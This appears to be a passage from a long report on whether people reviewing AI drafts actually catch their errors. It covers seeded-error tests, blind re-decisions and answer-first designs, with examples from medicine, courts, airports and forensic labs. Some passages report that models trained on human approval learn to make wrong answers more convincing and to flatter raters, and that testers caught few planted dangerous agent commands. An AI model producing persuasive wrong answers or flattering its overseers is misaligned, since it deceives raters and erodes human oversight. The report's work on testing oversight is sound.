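Many real reviewers get little feedback of this kind. Utah's judges, for example, seldom learn that they approved a bad warrant.

| Reviewers | Share of AI outputs that were wrong | Wrong outputs they didn't follow |
|---|---|---|
| Puzzle solvers, first experiment | About half | 20% |
| Puzzle solvers with payment and feedback | About half | 42% |
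| Students arguing with an always-wrong chatbot, no feedback | All | 52% |
| Spanish family doctors | 36% | 43% |
| Law students with quotations from the file | 2–13% | More than half |

These figures show that a catch rate well below half is common among attentive people who know they are in a study. They don't give a general human catch rate, because the tasks differ in difficulty and in how easily a person could check the answer. Anthropic's paid testers caught 13.6% of planted dangerous commands, a lower rate than that of any group in the table.

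### Why do people miss the errors?

Anchoring is the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. A reviewer who reads the AI's diagnosis before examining the patient may look for symptoms that fit it. None of these experiments isolated anchoring, which would require varying whether people see the AI's answer before or after reaching their own. Participants in the experiments by Jones and colleagues committed to an answer before seeing the AI's and still changed it, so anchoring on the AI's answer can't be the whole explanation.

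Reviewers have little reason to keep looking when errors are rare. If 1% of drafts are wrong, someone who reviews 50 of them has a 60% chance of seeing no errors (0.99 to the power of 50). To isolate this cause, researchers would have to test the same task at several error rates. Most of these experiments used error rates far higher than a system has in normal use, which probably makes reviewers look better than they would be at work. But a wrong answer in a study harms nobody, and people may be more careful with a real patient.

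The effect of fluent, responsive argument is easier to test. Jones and colleagues found that conversations with an assistant were substantially more persuasive than a plain hint that stated its answer. In a separate experiment, chatbots persuaded people 83% of the time and human advisers 65%. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of medical studies, describes an experiment in which the same incorrect advice reduced doctors' accuracy by a similar amount whether it was labelled as coming from an AI system or a human expert. Together these results suggest that the quality of the argument matters more than whether it is attributed to an AI or a human, at least when the supposed human is an expert.

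An AI system can mislead reviewers by leaving something out as well as by persuading them. Sánchez describes a study in which ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 mammograms with and without AI prompts. For cancers that the AI had failed to mark, their median detection rate was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. The readers apparently took the absence of a mark to mean that no cancer was there. Richard Posner had much the same worry about a law clerk who omits a problem from the draft.

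Time pressure does not clearly make people more likely to follow an AI's wrong advice. In Shaw and Nave's second experiment, 228 of 485 people had a 30-second limit per puzzle. The limit lowered accuracy without the chatbot from 46.9% to 32.6%. Frequent users of the chatbot also did worse when it was wrong, getting 12.1% of those puzzles right compared with 20.4% without the limit. But people who consulted it weren't clearly more likely to follow wrong advice under pressure (72.3% against 74.6%). In the pooled results, the limit mainly made people who rejected a wrong answer less likely to find the right one. In the Dutch survey of judges, reliance on assistants was also unrelated to time pressure.

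Reviewers who know less than the AI have less to check it against. In the 2023 study, bad suggestions hurt the least experienced radiologists most, and in Shaw and Nave's first experiment, people who scored higher on a short intelligence test followed fewer of the AI's wrong answers. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (Hayden, Blanco and colleagues, 2026) found that medical students gained most from AI when their own diagnoses were weakest, but didn't seem able to tell whether it was helping or harming them. Researchers can't assign skill at random, so these comparisons don't isolate its effect. People who trust AI more also follow it more, and in Shaw and Nave's second experiment, trust predicted whether people followed the AI but test scores did not.

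Loss of practice could lower a reviewer's skill over time. The direct evidence is one study of colonoscopies by 19 experienced doctors in Poland. Before their clinics introduced AI, the doctors found adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of procedures. In the three months afterwards, they found them in 22.4% of the procedures they did without AI. Sánchez points out that nobody assigned the AI at random, so a change in the mix of patients or a seasonal effect could explain the drop. Even if AI caused it, three months is too short to show whether the loss lasts.

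### When a missed error trains the next model

When people grade outputs to train a model, the model learns from the errors they miss. Grading long answers is slow, so a developer might give raters an AI assistant that reads each answer first and suggests a grade.

Suppose a rater accepts the assistant's grade without checking 80% of the time, and catches 70% of its errors the rest of the time:

*share of errors caught = (1 − 0.80) × 0.70 = 0.14*

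The rater checks a fifth of the items and catches only 14% of the assistant's errors overall. If the assistant misgrades 500 answers, 430 of the wrong grades go into the training data as human judgments. Catching 90% of the errors in the checked items would raise the overall rate only to 18%. Checking half of the items instead would raise it to 35%.

The calculation assumes that the rater is equally likely to skip the check whether the assistant is right or wrong. A rater who checks more often when the assistant is wrong will catch more mistakes. But the hypothetical rater is similar to Shaw and Nave's participants, who followed 73.2% of the wrong answers they were given and corrected 19.7%. Those participants weren't professional raters, though, and their chatbot was wrong far more often than a useful grading assistant would be.

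Hiring more raters doesn't necessarily help. If three raters like this grade an answer independently and the majority decides, at least two of them will catch the error about 5% of the time. Their agreement would be weak evidence that the grade is right, as it is with judges who share a bench memo.

Errors that come from an assistant are worse for training than the same number of random errors. Random errors push the model in different directions and partly cancel out. An assistant that overrates confident answers with invented sources does so every time, so the model learns to write such answers.

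In 2024 Wen and colleagues found that training a model on human approval can make its wrong answers more convincing to the people who evaluate them. If raters approve a persuasive wrong answer, the model learns to produce more like it. Raters would then catch a smaller share of the errors in the answers they check. In the example above, if that share fell from 70% to 50%, raters would catch only 10% of all errors.

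The persuasion experiments show that such a model might learn to flatter its raters. Jones and colleagues found that flattery was the strategy most closely associated with changing someone's mind, and that arguing for the truth gave an adviser an advantage only when the other person was already confident in their initial answer. To avoid rewarding flattery, a developer therefore needs some answers whose correctness can be checked without relying on the rater, such as programs that can be run against tests.

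### Isn't it rational to rely on a better AI?

A reviewer who follows the AI may simply be playing the odds. Suppose an AI system answers yes-or-no questions correctly 95% of the time, a reviewer does so 80% of the time, and their errors are unrelated. They will disagree on 23% of questions:

- the AI is right and the reviewer wrong on 19% (0.95 × 0.20)
- the reviewer is right and the AI wrong on 4% (0.05 × 0.80)

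When a reviewer and the AI disagree, the AI is right about 83% of the time. A reviewer who can't tell which disagreements the AI is wrong about will get the best results by always deferring to it, but will then catch none of its mistakes.

Even the puzzle solvers did reasonably well by deferring. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, the chatbot was wrong about half the time, but people working alone were wrong slightly more often. People with the chatbot solved about 51% of the puzzles, averaged over its right and wrong answers, while people without it solved 46%.

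People can also rely on AI too little. In a randomised trial that Sánchez describes, Goh and colleagues gave 50 doctors difficult written cases. Doctors with access to GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, and those without it 74%. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, so most of these doctors would have scored higher by copying its answers. Goh and colleagues suggested, but didn't test, that some doctors dismissed correct answers that contradicted their first impression. The case for deferring to AI has become stronger since the trial. *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (Medical Economics, 2026) lists reports of newer models outperforming doctors at diagnosis, choosing tests and recommending treatment.

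Deferring to the AI is the better bet only if the reviewer cannot tell which outputs are suspect. The law students could check whether the date was on the cited page, so they could follow the AI in general and still override it in particular cases. The Spanish doctors seem to have had more trouble doing this. AI assistance helped them greatly in the hardest quarter of cases, but it lowered their accuracy by about 8 percentage points in the easiest quarter. This result was exploratory, but the doctors should have been able to rely on their own judgment in the easy cases.

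### Better results without better checking

The strongest evidence for AI assistance comes from a Swedish breast-screening trial, whose final results Gommers and colleagues published in January 2026. The trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to either standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or AI-supported reading.

| Outcome | Two radiologists | With AI support |
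|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 5.0 | 6.4 |
| Share of cancers that screening caught | 73.8% | 80.5% |
| Healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Cancers that appeared between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.76 | 1.55 |

The difference in the last row could be due to chance, but the result shows that the AI-supported group did no worse. Radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%. The trial didn't measure deaths or how many harmless cancers doctors treated.

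This result is what matters to a woman deciding whether to attend screening. It doesn't show how often the radiologists caught the AI's mistakes, because the trial compared two complete screening arrangements. The result would look the same whether the radiologists often corrected the AI or the AI was good and they mostly followed it.

Radiologists can even find more cancers overall with an AI's help while catching fewer of the ones it misses. Suppose an AI marks 80 of 100 cancers. Radiologists working without it find 74% of the cancers it would mark and 74% of those it would miss, or 74 in total. With the AI, they confirm 73 of the 80 marked cancers but find only 8 of the 20 unmarked ones, down from about 15, and their total rises to 81. These numbers are invented, but the fall from 15 to 8 is about as steep as the one among the British screening readers.

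Output figures for judges have the same limitation. Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026), in *Courts of Tomorrow*, randomly assigned 1,559 Pakistani trial judges to receive an AI assistant called JudgeGPT with training in its use, JudgeGPT with only general training, or no assistant. In districts where a typical share of judges had the tool and the specific training, courts resolved about 6% more cases, and appeals fell slightly. Fewer appeals could mean that rulings were better or that the losing side found a well-written ruling harder to attack. The appeal rate also doesn't show what the judges did when JudgeGPT was wrong. The training did steer them towards tasks such as improving their own text and away from open-ended legal questions, whose answers are harder to check.

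To rely on an AI wisely, a reviewer also needs to know how accurate it is, and reviewers usually can't learn that from their own work with it. Participants in the experiments by Jones and colleagues couldn't distinguish an assistant that was always right from one that was always wrong until someone told them the answers. Hospitals have had the same problem with the Epic Sepsis Model, a program that warns of a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of US hospitals used it before anyone had evaluated it independently. When researchers compared its warnings with the records of 38,455 hospital stays, they found that it had missed two-thirds of the cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false. Doctors had seen the alerts one patient at a time, so they couldn't count the cases it missed.

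## How can an organisation test whether its reviewers are still judging?

An organisation can measure its reviewers' catch rate with seeded errors, which are known mistakes placed among real drafts. Two other tests don't require planted mistakes. In a blind re-decision, a second person decides a random sample of cases without seeing the draft. In an opposing-drafts test, reviewers get drafts that argue for different results in the same cases, and the organisation checks whether their decisions follow the drafts.

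One way to check that a reviewer's input is meaningful, according to the ICO's *Human review*, is "mystery shopping", in which testers supply deliberately misleading information. In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues want AI developers to report how many planted flaws get past both their automated monitors and their staff. They note that outside testers have planted failures to test the automated monitors at Anthropic and OpenAI, but that nobody has published a comparable test of the people behind those monitors. Anthropic's test with planted commands used paid testers, not the employees who oversee the company's own agents.

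### Planting a mistake that nobody will act on

A tester makes a seeded error by changing one thing in a draft that someone has already verified. The change should resemble a mistake the drafter might make. *Counting the Bandages* (2026), which tested an AI reviewer on short financial briefs, planted figures from the wrong period, figures from another company and transposed digits. In a legal draft, the tester might count a deadline from the wrong date or attribute one witness's statement to another. Mistakes that reviewers have missed in real files are good models.

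Some of the planted errors should be omissions. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave them to several AI reviewers. The best one caught 71, and together they caught 93. The seven they all missed were omissions. *From Process to Evidence* (Williams, 2026) explains why omissions are hard to find in legal drafts. Nothing in the text points to what is missing, so the reviewer has to redo the drafter's work.

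The tester also needs to confirm that each planted error is actually an error. For *Tampered ML* (2026), human reviewers compared an original research design with an altered copy and chose the sounder one. After choosing, they learned what the flaw was and judged whether it was fair and consequential. If experts can't agree that the altered version is worse, a reviewer who accepts it hasn't missed an error.

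The test must also include correct drafts, so that the organisation can measure how often reviewers wrongly override them (the false override rate). *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) describes a suitable design, in which each paper appears in one clean copy and three altered copies, each with only a few errors that range from subtle to blatant.

The Houston Forensic Science Center, which analyses evidence for the city's police, has hidden fake cases among real ones since 2015. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) describes how. Quality staff invent a suspect with an online name generator, buy blood with a known alcohol content and send it through the police property room. Police officers lend their names to the requests, and the staff tell each of them about the fake case so that they won't give it away if an analyst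 calls with a question.

The laboratory also has to stop the fakes from contaminating real investigations. It assigns fake fingerprints only to property and other nonviolent crimes, because examiners search prints from those crimes only in a local database, where the laboratory has registered volunteers under false names. Before any DNA profile can enter the national database, analysts compare it with an internal list that includes the profiles used in the tests.

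An office that plants errors in AI drafts needs a way to stop any errors that reviewers approve from taking effect. The safest method is to use an invented applicant or a closed case, so that no real person gets the wrong decision if that safeguard fails. When the test involves an AI agent, the tester can run the dangerous command on an isolated copy of the system.

By the end of 2018, Houston's analysts had satisfactorily completed 901 fake cases and recognised 51 of them as fakes. Some forms had handwriting too neat for a police officer, so the quality staff began writing with their non-dominant hand. One crowbar had fingerprints where nobody would naturally hold it. Analysts who correctly report a fake get a Starbucks gift card, and those who wrongly report a real case pay a dollar. The reports help the staff disguise the fakes better and show which test results to treat with caution.

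In one fake drug case, the analyst reported methamphetamine as well as the expected cocaine. The analyst was right, because the quality staff had contaminated the sample while preparing it. An organisation that marked reviewers against its answer key without investigating unexpected answers would have counted the analyst's correct answer as an error.

The materials for most of these tests were cheap. In 2018, the laboratory spent about $29,000 on toxicology samples but less than $400 on supplies for each of the other sections. Staff time costs more. Hundl and colleagues estimate that a programme needs at least two full-time people. Planting errors in text should require even fewer supplies, but whoever plants them has to know the subject well enough to make them believable.

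### How many planted errors are enough?

Suppose reviewers catch 30 of 50 planted errors. The estimated catch rate is 60%, but the 95% confidence interval, which allows for luck in a sample this size, runs from about 46% to 72%. If they catch 6 of 10, the estimate is still 60%, but the interval runs from about 31% to 83%. The smaller test can't distinguish reviewers who catch a third of errors from reviewers who catch five-sixths.

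These intervals come from Wilson's formula, where *p* is the share caught and *n* is the number planted:

*interval = [p + 1.92/n ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n + 0.96/n²)] ÷ (1 + 3.84/n)*

If 2% of the 50 drafts a reviewer handles each day contain a planted error, the reviewer sees one planted error a day and needs ten working weeks to see 50. A team of ten would see 50 in a week. An organisation can therefore measure the team's average catch rate much faster than any one reviewer's, but the average can hide a reviewer who catches nothing.

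### What airports have learned from fake bombs

Airport security screeners rarely see a real bomb in an X-ray image. Many airports therefore use software that adds a stored image of a bomb, gun or knife to the X-ray of a passenger's bag, typically for 1–4% of bags. When a screener presses the button to report a suspected threat, the software immediately shows whether it was fake. If it was, the screener checks the bag again with the fake image removed.

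*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, by Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, analyses about 1.2 million of these projected threats, which 728 screeners at a European airport saw over four years. It examines how many each screener must see before a score reflects skill more than luck. Reliability here means the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between screeners.

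| Reliability | What the score is good enough for | Projected threats needed per screener, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | A first indication, or comparing groups | 125 |
| 0.8 | Decisions that affect the individual | 214 |
| 0.9 | The same decisions, ideally | 481 |

An office worker given one planted error a day would need about ten working months to see 214 of them. The numbers needed would differ in another job, because the reliability of the scores depends on how much reviewers' performance varies. At the airport, the numbers rose as screeners improved or got used to the images. Once nearly every screener was catching about 90%, the scores no longer distinguished the best screeners from those who were only good.

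The airport also sent people through security with real prohibited items, and screeners who caught more of the projected threats were more likely to find these too. But they found 79% of the real items, a lower rate than for the projected ones. A score on planted errors may therefore be a good way to compare reviewers or track changes over time, but overstate how many real errors they catch.

The airport couldn't calculate a false alarm rate because screeners reject many bags for reasons such as oversized liquids, and the system recorded only the total number of rejections.

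### How screeners recognise the fakes

Threat image projection software can place a bomb so that it seems to pass through the solid heel of a shoe, or at an odd angle to everything else in the tray. It can also put a gun on top of a small purse, where no terrorist would hide it. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, had 51 screeners rate 600 projected images. After adjusting for how they had chosen the images, the researchers found that 34% contained a visual flaw or an implausible scenario.

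The flaws made less difference than this figure suggests. *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2025) describes a later experiment with 83 screeners. Threats at an unnatural angle were easier to catch, but threats that passed through other objects were not. About one image in six had the wrong angle. The researchers estimated that the airport's miss rate would rise only from 11.7% to 12.8% without this flaw.

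Planted drafts could have similar flaws, such as a missing email history, a file number out of sequence or one paragraph in a different style. A tester can check for these by asking experienced reviewers to guess which drafts in a mixed batch are planted. If the reviewers guess better than chance, the planted drafts need to look more like real ones.

### Do planted errors keep people alert?

People miss more targets when targets are rare, so planting extra ones might improve detection as well as measure it. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) tested this with students who searched for a letter T among similar shapes. The T appeared in 10% of the ordinary displays. When the researchers mixed in 50 extra displays that all contained a T, and told students afterwards where it had been, the students found more of the Ts in the ordinary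 displays without raising more false alarms.

In the next experiment, students searched for either a T or an O. When all the extra displays contained the same letter, students got better at detecting that letter but not the other. Eye tracking in a further experiment showed that students looked first at shapes resembling the letter the researchers had planted more often. By the same logic, an office that plants only false citations may make its staff better at catching those but no better at noticing a missing witness.

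Less controlled evidence from real airports supports the same conclusion. Becker and colleagues cite research in which detection improved at airports that adopted projected threats, compared with airports that hadn't, and screeners found the work more engaging.

Planted threats can help measure fatigue, though they don't prevent it. CASRA (2018), a Swiss security research centre, describes a study that used projected threats and found that screeners' performance dropped after ten minutes when the workload was high. EU rules limit continuous screening to 20 minutes, although *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* notes that little is known about how performance changes over that time. People who approve AI drafts may have no such limit.

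Testing with fakes can also teach reviewers to dismiss real errors. Buser and colleagues warn that screeners who only ever see fake threats may assume a bag is safe once the software says it contains no fake. Similarly, a reviewer who reports an error and learns that nobody planted it could assume there is no error. The organisation should treat the report as a real error until someone has checked it.

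### Deciding again without the draft

In a blind re-decision, the organisation takes a random sample of finished cases, including both drafts the reviewer accepted and drafts they didn't. It removes the draft and the signed decision from each file, and a second qualified person decides the case from the evidence. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends a less demanding check, in which an auditor looks for rubber-stamping in a sample of cases where the reviewer agreed with the draft. An auditor who can see the first reviewer's decision may be drawn towards the same answer.

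The test doesn't require anyone to invent errors, so it can uncover kinds of mistake no tester thought of. But it takes a lot of work, because the second person has to do the whole job.

The results mean little without knowing how often reviewers ordinarily disagree. At the Houston laboratory, a second firearms examiner normally sees the first examiner's notes and conclusions. When managers hid them in 40 cases, the two examiners initially reached different conclusions in eight, all of which they resolved by discussion. Neither examiner had deferred to the other, so an office that found the same 20% disagreement between signed decisions and blind re-decisions couldn't conclude that the draft was responsible.

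To measure ordinary disagreement, the organisation needs two people to decide the same files without seeing the draft. If the signed decisions differ from these blind ones much more often than the blind ones differ from each other, the draft may be changing reviewers' decisions.

Finding no such gap doesn't prove that the reviewers are judging. In the earlier example, an AI system is right on 95% of yes-or-no questions and a person is right on 80%. A reviewer who signs every AI draft without judging it would disagree with a person working alone on 23% of cases, which is less often than two people working alone would disagree with each other (2 × 0.80 × 0.20 = 32%).

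A more informative comparison uses only the files in which both blind deciders rejected the draft's result, which in this example would be about 70 of 1,000. A third person working alone would also reject the draft's result in about 33 of those 70. If the original reviewers rejected it in only two or three, they were probably following the draft. This comparison requires 2,000 extra decisions, and the 33 is only an estimate, because in practice people tend to make the same mistakes on the same hard cases.

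### Giving reviewers opposite drafts

An opposing-drafts test checks whether reviewers would decide a file differently if they were given a different draft, which a signature can't show. The organisation takes closed files, removes the outcome and prepares two drafts for each, one granting the request and one refusing it. It then gives each reviewer one version at random, so that different people decide the same file with opposite drafts.

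Suppose reviewers grant 70% of requests when the draft is favourable and 40% when it is unfavourable. Each decision in the test belongs to one of four groups:

- the reviewer would grant the request with either draft
- the reviewer would refuse it with either draft
- the reviewer would follow whichever draft arrived
- the reviewer would do the opposite of whichever draft arrived

Both the 70% and the 40% include those who would grant either way. The rest of the 70% are followers and the rest of the 40% are contrarians, so the share of followers minus the share of contrarians is 30%. Since the share of contrarians can't be below zero, the draft determined at least 30% of decisions. The true share could be as high as 60% if many reviewers reacted against their drafts, but that seems unlikely.

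Small tests are unreliable here too. The 95% interval around the 30-point difference runs from about 17 to 43 points with 100 decisions for each version, but from about 1 to 59 points with 20 for each.

Some of this movement may be legitimate persuasion in close cases, so the test reveals more when it uses cases where experts agree on the correct outcome. If a reviewer would grant or refuse a clear case depending on the draft, they aren't deciding it on its merits.

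The Dutch experiment with judicial assistants' memos comes close to this design. Comparison with a third group, which read no memo, showed that nearly all the movement in the judges' ratings came from the memo favouring the family. An organisation should include such a group if it can. The judges rated a likelihood instead of giving a decision, so the experiment doesn't show what share of real decisions would change.

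Shaw and Nave's first puzzle experiment fits the arithmetic better, although its participants weren't professional reviewers. People with access to the chatbot were 39.5 percentage points more accurate when it was right than when it was wrong. By the same reasoning, at least 39.5% of their results depended on which answer the chatbot had available. The very experienced radiologists in the mammogram study had a similar gap of about 37 points.

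AI makes this test easier to run, because the same system can argue both sides of a file in the same style. The two drafts still need to be about equally strong. If the facts all favour one result, an honest draft for the other will be weak, and a reviewer can reject it without opening the file. If the system strengthens that draft with false claims, the test measures both whether reviewers follow the recommendation and whether they catch errors.

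Testing reviewers on closed files harms no one, but the reviewers will know it is a test. They may take more care because someone is watching, or less because nobody's claim depends on the answer. The result can also go out of date. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes a 2018 study by Stevenson in which Kentucky judges adjusted to a risk tool's recommendations and then drifted back to their old habits. A single test soon after a new system arrives may therefore be a poor guide to how people use it a year later.

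### Asking for the best counter-argument

The simplest check is a short conversation. A colleague picks a recent decision at random, learns the file, and asks the reviewer to explain the decision without looking at the text. The colleague then asks for the best argument against the decision and for a fact that would have changed it. The conversation takes perhaps ten minutes, plus the time needed to learn the file.

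Very little evidence supports this kind of test. Kasneci and Kasneci propose a related safeguard, a field in which reviewers justify a decision in their own words, but they don't test it.

The check mainly measures whether the reviewer understood and remembers the case. Someone with a good memory who read and understood a clear draft could answer all the questions, particularly if the draft discussed the counter-argument. A careful judge who has decided 40 cases since then might struggle. Asking for a relevant fact that the draft left out would reveal more, because the reviewer could have learned it only from the file or the hearing. Until someone compares people's answers with their catch rates, a poor answer justifies a closer look at the decision but doesn't establish that the reviewer has stopped judging.

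### Why a pass may not carry over

People tend to do better when they recognise a test. Hundl and colleagues describe a national study from 1977 that sent forensic laboratories some samples they knew were tests and others disguised as ordinary work. The laboratories produced more false positives and more false negatives on the disguised samples. Pistillo and colleagues expect tests at AI companies to overstate detection for the same reason. Reviewers can know that planted errors exist, as airport screeners do, as long as they can't tell which drafts contain them.

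Mixing easy and hard errors can also produce a misleading average. Suppose 20 of the 50 planted errors in the earlier example were blatant, but real errors in the office's drafts are mostly subtle.

| Severity | Planted | Caught | Catch rate | Share of real errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blatant | 20 | 20 | 100% | 10% |
| Clear | 15 | 8 | 53% | 30% |
| Subtle | 15 | 2 | 13% | 60% |

The test result is 60%, but weighting each rate by how common that type of error is in practice gives about 34%. The organisation seldom knows the figures in the last column, because nobody has found the subtle errors, so it should report the rates separately. Blind re-decisions can give a rough idea of what the tests leave out, since they don't depend on which errors a tester can imagine.

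The definition of a pass also matters. Neuman, Hundl and colleagues (2022), in *Blind testing in firearms*, report on 51 fake cases in which Houston's examiners compared bullets and cartridge cases. The examiners never declared a false match or wrongly ruled one out. But they answered "inconclusive" for 31% of the pairs fired from the same gun and 74% of those fired from different guns, and the laboratory counted these answers as satisfactory. Many were probably right, since the testers had deliberately included poor samples. But an examiner who always answered "inconclusive" would never make an error on this measure. A reviewer of AI drafts could similarly avoid errors by sending every difficult case to a supervisor, so the test should count referrals separately from the errors a reviewer catches.

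### What to do with a low score

EU rules require extra training for screeners whose scores on projected threats fall below a threshold, and some airports reward or penalise staff according to their scores. Buser and colleagues recommend a reliability of at least 0.8 before a score has consequences for an individual. Few offices could plant enough errors to make their scores that reliable. A reviewer who caught 6 of 10 planted errors may be no worse than a colleague who caught 8, especially if they were given different errors.

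A whole team may score low because its workload is too heavy, however hard its members try. The AI reviewer in *Counting the Bandages* caught a third of the planted errors when it could look up one figure per brief, and all of them when it could look up nine. That experiment didn't involve people, but an organisation can try something similar by repeating its own test with twice as much time per draft. If the catch rate rises sharply, workload is a more likely cause of the low score than lack of effort.

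Staff should know in advance that tests take place, what the organisation will do with the results and how to challenge the marking if they believe their answer was right. With judges, the organisation would probably also have to keep individual scores from anyone who decides on promotion or discipline. Courts protect judges' independence by shielding them from questions about how they reached a decision, and an administrator who could punish a judge for disagreeing with an answer key would threaten that independence.

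## Does it help to decide before seeing the draft?

Some safeguards make the reviewer think about a case before the drafter's view arrives. Researchers call them cognitive forcing functions, meaning steps that make a person stop and think before carrying on. They come in several versions:

- The reviewer records a provisional answer, then sees the draft and may revise the answer.
- The reviewer studies the evidence first and sees the recommendation later.
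- The reviewer sees the AI's view only on request.
- The reviewer chooses the outcome and the main reasons, and the drafter then writes the text.

### Meals and dog X-rays

Much of the current interest comes from an experiment that Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos reported in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). They showed 199 people pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others had to answer first, click a button to see the suggestion, or wait 30 seconds for it.

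| When the AI was wrong | Followed the AI | Picked the right ingredient |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestion shown immediately | 64% | 8% |
| Answer first, on request or delayed | 48% | 27% |
| No AI | – | 49% |

The extra step recovered a little under half of the accuracy that people lost to wrong suggestions. But it made no clear difference to accuracy across all the questions (57% against 56%), so people probably did slightly worse when the AI was right. The three versions of the extra step produced similar results, so the experiment doesn't show that committing to an answer works better than a half-minute pause.

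Participants rated the versions with an extra step as somewhat more complex, but didn't clearly trust or like them less. The step was more helpful to people who enjoy hard thinking than to those who don't, at least on the full task of finding the ingredient to remove and choosing the best replacement. On the simpler task of finding the ingredient, both groups improved by about the same amount.

In *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022), 19 veterinary radiologists examined 40 X-rays of dogs and decided whether each of 33 possible findings was present. Eleven saw the AI's assessment from the start, and eight saw it only after recording their own.

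| | AI visible from the start | Own answer first |
|---|---|---|
| Reported a finding that the AI had flagged | 71% | 65% |
| Accuracy on all findings | 91% | 90% |
| Accuracy when the AI was right* | 96% | 94% |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong* | 62% | 66% |

*Only findings on which radiologists usually agree.

The AI flagged a finding when its confidence reached 60%, which allows a closer test comparing findings just below and just above that threshold. Radiologists who saw the AI's output from the start reported 20% of the findings just below it and 48% of those just above, a jump of 28 percentage points. Radiologists who answered before seeing the output reported 25% and 40%, a jump of 15 points. Their answers hardly depended on the flags, so some of the first group's jump must come from differences in the findings themselves. The flag probably accounts for the rest, roughly 13 points.

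Answering first didn't take longer. Both groups averaged about 190 seconds per image. But the radiologists who answered first changed only 70 of their 10,560 answers after seeing the AI's, and rated its help as less useful than the other group did. They kept their independence largely by ignoring the AI, which was more accurate than they were (94% against 90%). With 19 participants, differences of a few points are uncertain. Fogliato and colleagues describe two earlier experiments, one of which found a marginal gain from answering first and the other no difference.

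### Does the first answer survive?

Deciding on a provisional answer first helps only if the reviewer sticks to it when the draft is wrong. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024), 150 people read witness statements in three criminal cases and rated the probability of guilt as high, medium or low. In the last case, the assessment from a supposed AI system contradicted the witness statements. Of the people who judged that case before seeing the assessment, 66% were right, compared with 37% of those who judged it after.

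The people who had judged first then saw the wrong assessment and had to confirm or modify their judgment. Their accuracy fell to 43%, not clearly better than the 34% of people who had started with the AI's assessment. Only 10 of the 74 finally agreed with the AI. Another 32 chose "medium", perhaps as a compromise between the witnesses' evidence and the AI's assessment. In a second experiment, 260 people judged nine cases, three of them with wrong AI assessments. About 31% of those who judged first got all three of those cases right after seeing the AI's assessments, compared with 30% of the others.

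Asking people for a first answer and then letting them overwrite it may achieve very little, as the chatbot experiments by Jones and colleagues also suggested. Agudo and colleagues propose letting the person decide, using the AI as a second opinion, and sending disagreements to someone else, but they didn't test this.

Even if answering before seeing the draft doesn't improve the decision, recording that first answer makes the reviewer's behaviour easier to measure. In cases where an organisation later learns the truth, it can compare the first and final answers and count how often reviewers corrected a mistake after seeing the draft, and how often they replaced a right answer with a wrong one. With only the final answer, it can't tell whether a reviewer agreed with the draft independently or deferred to it.

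### When the AI knows better

People can also stick with a wrong first answer. In *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2026) gave 97 doctors difficult written kidney cases. The 53 doctors in the AI group recorded up to three diagnoses, then saw suggestions from GPT-5 and could revise their list. In 178 responses, the doctor was wrong at first and GPT-5 was right. The doctors corrected only 85 (48%) of these.

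Only one of 69 right first answers became wrong after the doctor saw a wrong suggestion. The 69 appear to be all the right first answers, including those GPT-5 agreed with, so the figure doesn't show how often doctors resisted when the AI contradicted them.

The first answers were also worse in the AI group. Before seeing the suggestions, those doctors included the right diagnosis 25% of the time, compared with 37% for doctors with no AI. Chance may explain part of the gap, but people may also put less work into a provisional answer if they expect help. A reviewer who is required to answer before seeing the draft can comply by typing the first thing that comes to mind.

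With the suggestions, the AI group reached 57.5%, while GPT-5 alone scored 77.1%. No group saw the suggestions before deciding, so the trial can't show how much the order contributed to the gap.

The earlier example of an AI system that is right on 95% of yes-or-no questions, and a reviewer who is right on 80%, shows what clinging to a first answer can cost. If their errors are unrelated, then in 1,000 cases both are wrong in 10, only the AI is wrong in 40 and only the reviewer is wrong in 190. Suppose the reviewer answers first and reconsiders whenever the AI disagrees:

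*final errors = 10 + 40 × (share of right answers abandoned) + 190 × (1 − share of wrong answers corrected)*

If the reviewer never abandons a right answer of their own and corrects 48% of the wrong ones, about 109 errors remain, down from the 200 they would make alone. Their catch rate is an excellent 80%, but signing every AI answer unread would leave only 50 errors. To do better, the reviewer would have to correct more than 79% of their own mistakes. At the 48% rate, the safeguard is worth having only if a missed AI error does at least about two and a half times as much harm as a wrongly rejected answer.

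A trial that compared the two orders directly also does not support making doctors answer first. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 70 American doctors to use a customised GPT-4 either from the start of a case or after answering alone.

| | Average score for the whole case |
|---|---|
| Doctors before seeing the AI | 75% |
| Doctors who answered first, after seeing the AI | 82% |
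| Doctors who used the AI from the start | 85% |

The difference between the last two could be due to chance. But doctors who used the AI from the start scored about nine percentage points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps. Answering first took an average of 57 seconds longer per case, though this could also be due to chance. After the researchers excluded six doctors who hadn't followed the instructions, the gap grew to 92 seconds and was statistically clear. Because the AI alone scored close to 90%, the trial mostly tested how well doctors accept good advice and provides little evidence of how well they reject bad advice.

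### Evidence first, or help only on request

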